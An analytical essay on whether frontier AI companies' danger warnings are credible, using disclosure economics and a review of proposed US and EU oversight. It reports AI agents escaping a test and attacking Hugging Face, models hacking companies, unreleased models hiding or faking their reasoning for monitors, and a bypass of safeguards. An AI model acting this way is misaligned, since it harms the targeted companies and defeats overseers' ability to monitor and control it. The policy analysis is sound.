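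The charge that warnings are advertising fits some better than others. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview described an ability that security companies would pay for, while OpenAI's account of agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company described a defect. LeCun has also argued nearly the opposite of the advertising theory. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling the two chief executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. By 22 November LeCun was again accusing Amodei of a strategy, this time of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", as NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports. Both accusations could be true,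 but only if Amodei believes in the danger and also makes use of it.

A second charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that already exist. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, the environmental cost of data centres or the use of AI in war, where such systems "are already used to kill people" (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Her complaint is about the warnings' effect, so it could be right even if every warning were accurate. There is some evidence that the warnings don't have this effect. The September warnings followed a series of hacking incidents, which are already a present harm, and voters in the November midterm elections still turned firmly against data centres, according to The New Republic's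 *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*.

The most serious charge is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). In the magazine Reason's account (2025), capture works because rich companies can afford to comply with regulations and newcomers can't. A conservative opinion piece, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), adds that an audit is a fixed cost, whereas liability for damage grows with what a product does. It points out that Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace asked for audits and left out liability.

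The arithmetic behind the charge is sound. The most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed would cost several million dollars a year. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $5 million annual audit would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% of its revenue, but it would cost a start-up that takes in $10 million a year half of its revenue.

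Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's point that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Exempt start-ups don't have to comply, so the charge of self-interest largely fails against such rules. It has more force when the rules concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have copied it, so a rule requiring this would shut out open-weight developers of any size. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Amodei denies ever having sought a ban on open models. Outsiders can settle much of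 this by reading a proposed rule to see whom it binds, which is easier than establishing his motives.

Regulatory capture and danger can also coexist. Kahn compares AI to restaurants, where large chains probably find the rules easier to meet than small owners do, but diners are still better off with food inspections.

Sacks has also proposed a test of sincerity. On 13 September, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that they need nobody's permission because they lead the field, and that if they insist on regulation first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". It is reasonable to demand action, but a developer that sincerely feared its rivals would also want everyone to slow down together, so its refusal to stop alone does not show whether its warning is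 sincere. Zvi reads Anthropic's stock market prospectus as saying that the company will take in outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does, which both sides can claim as confirmation.

### Were they worried before they had anything to sell?

In October 2026 the writer Scott Alexander replied to the critics in a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He called the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false" and gave three arguments, some stronger than others.

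His first point is that experts outside the companies are just as concerned. He cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The survey asked the question in several ways, and the published summary gives a range of 38% to 51%, so Alexander used the highest figure. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and have campaigned about the danger since 2023. Bengio is the better example of an outsider, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely.

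People with no AI product to sell do worry, which refutes the idea that companies invented the fear. But saying they are "just as concerned" goes too far, because the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment, most of them superforecasters, put the risk of catastrophe at around 0.1%. General worry about the coming decades also doesn't confirm a company's warning about a particular model.

Alexander notes that LeCun, the member of the trio who isn't worried, also runs an AI company. That company, AMI Labs, raised a billion dollars in March to build a different kind of AI, and a collapse in confidence in language models could bring it more money, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest has the same reason to discount LeCun's reassurances.

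The second argument is better documented. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could learn to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and called for governments to regulate it. LeCun traces Amodei's supposed strategy to GPT-2, in 2019, but Amodei held his view of the risk at least five years earlier, when he had no company to protect.

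This is strong evidence that the founders are sincere, but a sincere warning can still give an outsider little evidence of danger. Suppose a worried founder warns about 90% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones, because almost any powerful model alarms them. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then only 1.125, so a reader who thought a model had a 30% chance of being dangerous should raise that to about 33%. Alexander himself describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that its work was too dangerous to release. That history is evidence that Amodei isn't inventing the danger, but it also makes his next warning less informative unless he supports it with evidence.

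A sincere belief can also be profitable. Altman remarked in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime there will be great companies". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his colleagues understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to win the race themselves. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* carries his statement in Croatian. If he is right, their fear leads them to do what an ordinary ambitious company would do without it. They then have little reason to re-examine the belief, and it can bias their judgement even if they aren't lying.

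Alexander's third argument is that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and there is evidence for this. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for the industry. Anthropic told investors that its public stance on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to a Politico report relayed in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. But Anthropic grew enormously during the months when it warned the most, and nobody knows how it would have done without the warnings, so this is the weakest of Alexander's arguments. Companies also often make bad decisions, so the plot could be foolish and still be real.

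### What economists would make of a warning

Economists have studied what a listener should conclude when the speaker has a stake in the answer. Four of their results apply here, each to a different kind of disclosure.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why silence can be a sign of bad results. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has run a safety test with a danger score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and that it can publish the score in a form outsiders can verify. If nobody published, outsiders would assume the average, 5.5, so developers with scores of 5 or less would gain by publishing. The remaining scores, 6 to 10, average 8, so developers with a 6 or 7 publish too. The average of the rest is then 9, so developers with an 8 publish, followed by those with a 9. Only a developer with a 10 has no reason to publish, so outsiders can infer that a developer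 that stays silent scored 10.

The result applies best to figures that a company certainly has. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic, in a draft prospectus reviewed by Reuters, called its safety work "resource-intensive" but did not give its cost. The reader in Grossman and Milgrom's theory would guess that the number was unimpressive. That guess was probably reasonable, since Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. But safety spending has no agreed definition, and the theory assumes that a company can publish a figure for free and that readers can easily verify it.

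It also assumes that outsiders know whether the developer wants its model to look more or less capable. A company selling to security firms would like a high score on a hacking test, while one that fears regulators would like a low score. When both audiences read the same system card, a missing score could have been low enough to put off customers or high enough to worry regulators.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unfavorable evidence can stay hidden when outsiders don't know whether it exists. If the ten scores are the same as before but there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, outsiders respond more mildly to silence, because the developer may have no result to publish. In the stable outcome, developers with scores from 1 to 6 publish, and those with scores from 7 to 10 stay silent. Outsiders estimate a silent developer's danger at about 6.4 on average. This average is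 correct, because 71% of silent developers never ran the test, but it understates the danger from a developer that scored 10. If outsiders were 90% sure that the test had taken place, only developers with a 9 or a 10 could hide their scores.

Incidents are the clearest case of this in AI, because when a developer says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has had no incidents or is withholding them. Dye's result implies that a list of the tests a developer ran, or a yearly statement of whether it had an incident, would be valuable even without details. With such a list, outsiders could again treat a missing result as a bad sign.

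Many warnings contain nothing to verify. On 24 September a reader could do little to check Amodei's prediction, reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that within six to 12 months AI might lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed claims like this, which listeners can't check and speakers can exaggerate without penalty. In their standard example, the true danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the speaker, who knows it, always wants listeners to believe a somewhat higher number. If the speaker wants to add 10 points, listeners can't trust an exact figure, but they can trust a statement that the danger is above or below 30, and will then estimate 65 or 15. When the truth is exactly 30, the speaker wants them to believe 40. Both estimates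 miss that by 25 points, so the speaker gains nothing by lying at the boundary. If the speaker wants to add 25 points or more, listeners learn nothing from what they say.

So a listener who thinks Amodei is slightly biased should conclude that he sees serious danger fairly soon and ignore the exact number of months, while one who shares LeCun's November view of him should ignore the prediction entirely. The two sides disagree about how large the bias is, and the theory can't be used to measure it. A forecast with a date is at least better than a vague one, because people will be able to check it by late 2027, and a forecaster who expects to be checked knows that being wrong could damage his reputation.

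An action that takes money or effort can persuade people when words alone can't. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a degree could help employers identify able workers even if it taught the workers nothing, as long as able workers found it easier to get. The action must be harder for someone whose claim is false, not just hard for everyone.

Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion in sales by delaying a release. If the model is dangerous, the delay also avoids $800 million in expected lawsuits and repairs, so the net cost is $200 million. If the model is harmless, the cost is the full $1 billion. With a reputation for caution worth $500 million, the developer will delay only if the model is dangerous, so outsiders can infer the danger from the delay. If the reputation is worth $2 billion, the developer will delay either way, and outsiders can't tell from the delay whether the model is dangerous.

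Sacks argued in his September post that slowing down would be "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability. He meant this to undermine their claim to altruism. By Spence's reasoning, that liability makes a delay more convincing evidence of danger, because companies whose models really might do damage save the most by delaying. The delay would be little evidence of the company's virtue, and it could still have a more mundane cause than danger.

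### What staff can add

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that many leaders chose their words to sound reasonable in public while admitting fear in private. This last claim runs against the marketing theory because it implies that the leaders' public warnings are milder than their beliefs.

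The whistleblower had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Someone who didn't believe the warning would have had good reason to wait two more months, so leaving early is a signal of the kind Spence described. However, he kept his shares in OpenAI, and fame or approval from fellow activists can also be a reward.

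Townhall's case against Coxon rests on his connections. According to its columnist, Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to groups funded through another Anthropic investor. The column is partisan, and these claims need checking. If they are true, Coxon had help with publicity and may share his donors' outlook, so his testimony should count for less as an independent opinion. But the connections don't explain why he would give up shares in the company he was supposedly helping.

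The sacrifice is evidence of what Coxon believes, but he could still be wrong. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared it would under pressure. Much of the rest concerned things that outsiders could already read about, such as references to being tested in models' reasoning. The response of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, is perhaps more telling. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, used his own name, and was well placed to know whether a plan existed.

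On 24 November Axios published a much broader account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the human monitors. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release such models safely. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

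Axios published no test records with the story, so outsiders can't tell which models the sources meant, how often control failed, or how strict the tests were. "Impossible to control" might describe an agent that defeated every safeguard the company had, or one that kept escaping from a badly built test environment, which is how LeCun describes the summer's incidents.

The sources' anonymity protects people who might lose their jobs or shares, so the reporter hears from many who would otherwise keep quiet. But an unnamed person faces no consequences for exaggerating, and readers can't judge whether the source ran the tests or only heard about them. Mills presumably knows who the sources are, so readers have to rely on her judgement and that of her editors.

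The weight of two dozen sources as evidence depends on how independent they are. Suppose each account is 1.5 times as likely if the models really are out of control as if they aren't. If the 24 accounts were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be almost 17,000, enough to convince nearly anybody. If all 24 people were describing the same three internal tests, the ratio would be closer to 3.4, and a reader who initially put the probability at 30% would raise it to 59%. Colleagues who read the same internal messages are probably much closer to the second case.

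Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so two dozen people would be roughly half of one percent of its staff, even if none of them came from OpenAI or from outside the companies. A reporter looking for worried employees could find that many in a company where most people were calm. The report is therefore good evidence that a serious internal argument exists, weaker evidence of how many employees are on each side, and still weaker evidence of whether the worried ones are right.

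The companies' replies make the story a little more credible. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply, as Axios quoted it, denied that such models existed or that staff were alarmed. A company would probably have refuted the story if it easily could, though press offices often avoid discussing unreleased products. Anthropic's statement that it might hold back is only talk until the company acts on it, so the training delay counts for more.

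### Warning investors while selling them shares

Anthropic published its prospectus in late October and listed its shares in November. The price initially rose by more than 34% on the first day, and the company's market value reached $2 trillion, so a 0.1% change in the share price is worth $2 billion. If investors reward caution even slightly, a short, well-publicised delay could pay for itself, and by Spence's reasoning it would then persuade nobody.

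The Associated Press suggested in September that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. Anthropic's need was not urgent. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, though it had also committed to spend several times that amount on future computing.

Anthropic's prospectus, as Zvi reads it, counts against the theory that its warnings are advertising, at least where investors are the audience. If danger attracted investors, the company would have had good reason to emphasise it there. Zvi examined the wording closely and concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down quite a lot, in an effort to sound like a normal company. The prospectus is long on risks, which cover 93 of its 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but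 US law requires companies to list their risks, and long lists are common, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Lying in a prospectus is also legally riskier than lying in a blog post. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the registration document, without proving that it meant to deceive them. Shareholders who sue over an interview or a social media post generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

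Investors who lose money will sue a company for leaving out a danger, but hardly ever for exaggerating one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's statement that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. This is weak evidence that Anthropic expects them to fail, because its lawyers would want the statement included either way. Reassurances are more informative, because a false one could be expensive. So are plain statements of fact, such as Anthropic's admission in its draft S-1 that a model's possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Vague warnings don't always protect a company. In 2023 a US appeals court let investors pursue Facebook over filings that presented the misuse of users' data as a mere possibility after it had happened. A listed developer that knows its models have resisted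 shutdown takes a similar legal risk if it writes only that they could.

Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so outside shareholders can't easily remove them for warning too much or slowing down. But their fortunes, and those of many employees, depend on the share price. This gives them all a stronger reason to keep quiet about a danger that might reduce sales or bring in regulators, so a specific, damaging admission from any of them is more believable than it was before the listing. A researcher who leaves before a vesting date to give a warning will now give up shares with a published price, so outsiders will be able to see how much money the researcher gave up.

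## How do governments decide on evidence they cannot fully check?

A government that is unsure what to make of a developer's warning can wait for more information, but the developer carries on in the meantime, so waiting is also a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

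### When is acting worth the cost?

Suppose that acting costs C, that a disaster would cost L, and that acting removes a share e of the risk. If the probability of the disaster is p, acting prevents p × e × L of harm on average, so it is worth the cost when:

p > C / (e × L)

The threshold depends heavily on how well the action works. The figures below are invented and assume that the disaster would cost 50.

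| Action | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (e) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works fully | 1 | 100% | 2% |
| Works poorly | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Works poorly and costs five times as much | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Cheap reporting rule | 0.05 | 5% | 2% |

The reporting rule barely reduces the risk, but it imposes so little burden that the threshold for adopting it is as low as for the action that eliminates the risk.

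The formula assumes a government must act now or never, but it can often wait for a better test. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and it could remove the danger entirely at a cost of 1. Acting now is better than doing nothing, which would lead to an average loss of 2.5. If a free and perfectly reliable test is due in six months, waiting for the result is better than acting now, unless a real danger has more than about a 39% chance of causing harm before then. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, that limit falls to about 8%. Waiting is less attractive in practice because real tests are neither free nor perfect. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, took eight weeks and still left the answer unclear.

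Nobody knows the true values of p, e and L. Setting the loss from a disaster at 10,000 instead of 50 lowers the threshold for the fully effective action to 0.01%, which could justify almost anything. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding what a minister should do.

The think tank IFP suggests how governments can act on the risks of letting AI systems do AI research without first settling how likely those risks are. It recommends measures that cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. For more burdensome steps, IFP proposes that the government decide in advance which automated research is too risky and at what level. If a company went past that limit, the government would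 encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or useful applications.

A rule that applies only once a company crosses a set line lets sceptics and worried people agree on it while disagreeing about the danger, because the sceptics expect that nobody will ever cross the line. But it is difficult to judge whether a company has crossed it, and whoever does so will probably have to rely on the company's own tests. Even with full access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating for the model's hacking ability.

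IFP also points out that the formula omits a risk of waiting. If serious harm occurs before a government has prepared, the public will demand action and may get a crude measure, such as a ban on AI data centres. Rules made late and in a panic can be as ineffective as rules made too early.

### How much proof should a law require?

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful AI models. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do without it.

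*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof favours inaction, because the evidence that reaches governments is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure and attract less research. A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth.

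Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

The historical comparison is limited because Casper and colleagues chose cases, tobacco and fossil fuels, in which the danger turned out to be real. To learn how often it is wise to demand more proof, we would also have to count false alarms. A second problem is that if missing evidence is a reason to regulate, and reassuring evidence from industry is suspect, it is hard to see what finding would ever count in favour of leaving a technology alone. This objection is weaker against their 15 proposals, which are mainly about finding and studying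 risks, than against using the same reasoning to support a ban.

After the veto, Newsom asked three senior academics for advice, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote up in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They accept evidence beyond harm that has already happened, including simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. They also want policy that produces evidence, an approach they call "trust but verify". Developers would have to publish information about their systems, the law would protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and users could report harm after a model's release.

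The strongest objection is that they never say how much evidence would be enough to stop a model. A government could collect reports for years, find each one too weak to act on, and keep asking for better ones. Casper and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the 2024 article, calling its milestones "unworkably vague". One milestone was a list of the ways AI could cause harm, and such a list already existed.

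Both groups therefore support rules that produce evidence. The formula also favours these rules because they are cheap. The groups still disagree about how much proof a government needs before taking an expensive step that is hard to reverse.

### What governments can demand, test and stop

Most existing measures give governments information, and few let them stop anything.

| Response | What triggers it | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? |
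|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission requests | No sign of danger needed to ask for documents | No | Yes, within the EU, as a last resort |
| California and New York disclosure laws | Size of the model and the company; incidents trigger reports | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Suspected unfair or deceptive conduct | Not without a settlement or further legal action | Not without a settlement or further legal action |
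| Tests by the UK and US institutes | The developer's agreement | No | No |
| White House accord | The companies' consent | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department's view of national security | No | Yes |

The European Commission has the widest formal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against their developers. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself. If a test raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale, the Commission can require safeguards, and it can also restrict or recall a model. More severe steps require stronger proof, much as they would under the formula. But a recall only affects models on the European market, so it would have been little use against the unreleased prototype that carried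 out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after the veto. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the bills that New York and Illinois were considering in 2025 combined published safety plans with annual outside audits. Illinois has since passed a law. A state can fine a company for hiding an incident, but the reporting rules let a company carry on after it fully reports a frightening one.

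The FTC, which is investigating the leading developers, enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can compel companies to hand over documents they would not give a researcher. However, it usually asks whether a company misled or harmed consumers, so a developer that told the truth about a very dangerous model would face less risk of FTC action than one that exaggerated the safety of a harmless model.

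Members of Congress have also asked for evidence. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, 23 House members wrote to Dario Amodei in August about the three companies that Claude models had hacked, and complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. Neither he nor Sam Altman, who received a similar letter, had publicly replied when MeriTalk published its story. Individual members can't compel anyone to provide documents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that in September Republican senator Josh Hawley was leading an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

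The testing institutes have the best technical evidence of any public body, as UK AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview and Astra showed. They get this evidence because developers give them access to their models. An institute that finds something alarming can warn ministers or publish its findings, but it has no power to block the model's release. If its warnings often delayed releases, developers might become less willing to cooperate.

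The White House accord depends even more on goodwill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump in September. The accord is voluntary, relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and leaves open later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Audits could still produce useful evidence, but signatories are not obliged to stop, whatever the auditors find.

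### Eighteen days in June

The US government can take leading models away from their users almost overnight, as it did with the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the evidence behind the order was that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied with the order.

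Two weeks later the Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. When it lifted the controls entirely, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The agreement gave the government some influence over Anthropic's later releases without a new law. The newspaper called the restrictions the first major use of export controls directly against AI models instead of chips.

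Outsiders have almost no way to judge the episode because neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the department. The flaw may have been dangerous and Anthropic may have fixed it, or it may have been minor and the government may have overreacted. Officials had a specific flaw to examine, which is far easier to act on than a prediction about future models. They could also reverse the order within weeks, so a mistaken order would have done less harm than a mistaken permanent ban.

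It still had drawbacks. Critics argued that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that Altman complained that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". An official who can decide in private which companies get the best model might favour friends or punish critics, and the public would lack the evidence to detect it. A published standard would make such abuse harder, though it might be slower to apply in an emergency.

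### Why the Trump administration refuses brakes

Trump mainly argues that the United States must win the AI race against China. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reports that he has signed orders to limit state regulation and has chosen to have intelligence agencies examine models before release under a voluntary arrangement. AP adds that he sees the industry as driving the American stock market. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax".

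These reasons affect different parts of the formula. If the fears are a hoax, p is close to zero. The stock market argument raises C, the cost of acting. The argument about China also raises C, because America could lose its lead, and lowers e, because Chinese developers could build the same dangerous systems anyway. In the third row of the first table, where an action costs five times as much and removes only a fifth of the risk, the government should act only if the danger is more than 50% likely. A president who believed those figures could accept that disaster was 30% likely and still refuse to slow down.

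The hoax claim is the weakest of these arguments. Hugging Face's records show that it was attacked, and three months earlier Trump's Commerce Department had treated a flaw in one model's safeguards as a threat to national security. The argument about China is much stronger, though how strong depends on whether rivals would stop too.

Competition with China is mainly an argument against stopping or slowing model training. Audits and incident reports cost the leading companies very little and give China no obvious advantage. Technology groups have a better objection to state rules of this kind when they argue that dozens of different versions would burden companies. A single federal rule would solve that problem, but the legislative framework that the White House sent Congress in March did not focus on catastrophic risk. According to AP, it asked for measures on children, electricity prices,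 intellectual property, censorship and education.

### What would count as proof under the bills in Congress

Several bills would let the government do more, and each defines the necessary evidence differently. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require large developers to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The department could issue an order if a model's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also issue one if a model sabotaged a shutdown command, hid its actions from monitors, or pursued a goal its developer never intended.

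The second set of triggers lets the government act before anyone dies, but most of the evidence for them would be in the developer's own logs. Anadolu describes federal inspections as coming after an order, to check that the company has obeyed it. So the department would often depend on the company or a whistleblower to learn that it had grounds for an order. The bill also covers only companies that offer the AI system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no outside users and no revenue, so OpenAI might have argued that the bill didn't apply.

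Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the case against the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use a kill switch fast enough to stop an attack. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse it, and warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. In the formula's terms, he thinks C is higher and e is lower than the bill's supporters assume. Both points are reasonable. The Hugging Face attack lasted several days, and OpenAI did not know about it until it was over, so a kill switch would not have helped.

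Thierer also said that the system behind the attack did what its makers had directed it to do, and Reason called the bill a reaction to a single incident. Later evidence weakened both claims. Within days Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its own models, and the OpenAI agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would create a position in the Commerce Department to receive incident reports and oversee independent auditors. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), developers would have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if this happens "outside a designed evaluation" and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The exclusion for evaluations is understandable, because developers would otherwise have to report tests in which they deliberately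 provoke deception. But much of the evidence about deceptive models comes from tests, and the Hugging Face attack began in one. The summary lists loss of control as a separate ground for reporting, without that exclusion, so a regulator could probably still have demanded a report on the attack.

An older Senate bill would require government tests even when officials have no reason to suspect a model is dangerous. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations be tested before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. This would largely solve the problem of access, but the government would also test harmless models and hold copies of the industry's most valuable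 secrets.

The bills also differ over who decides. The Kill Switch Act would let a cabinet secretary issue the order, while a draft that Anthropic has circulated would require officials to persuade a federal judge that the danger was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Involving a judge gives some protection against the misuse that Thierer fears. But imminence is hard to prove with evidence this uncertain, and a court could reasonably refuse to act on a finding that a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

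None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

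### Congress after the November elections

On 24 November, three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Axios published a story in which anonymous sources called unreleased models unsafe. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected senators' reactions the next day. Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies immediately. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, demanded a pause in advanced AI development. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted the public to hear directly from the employees.

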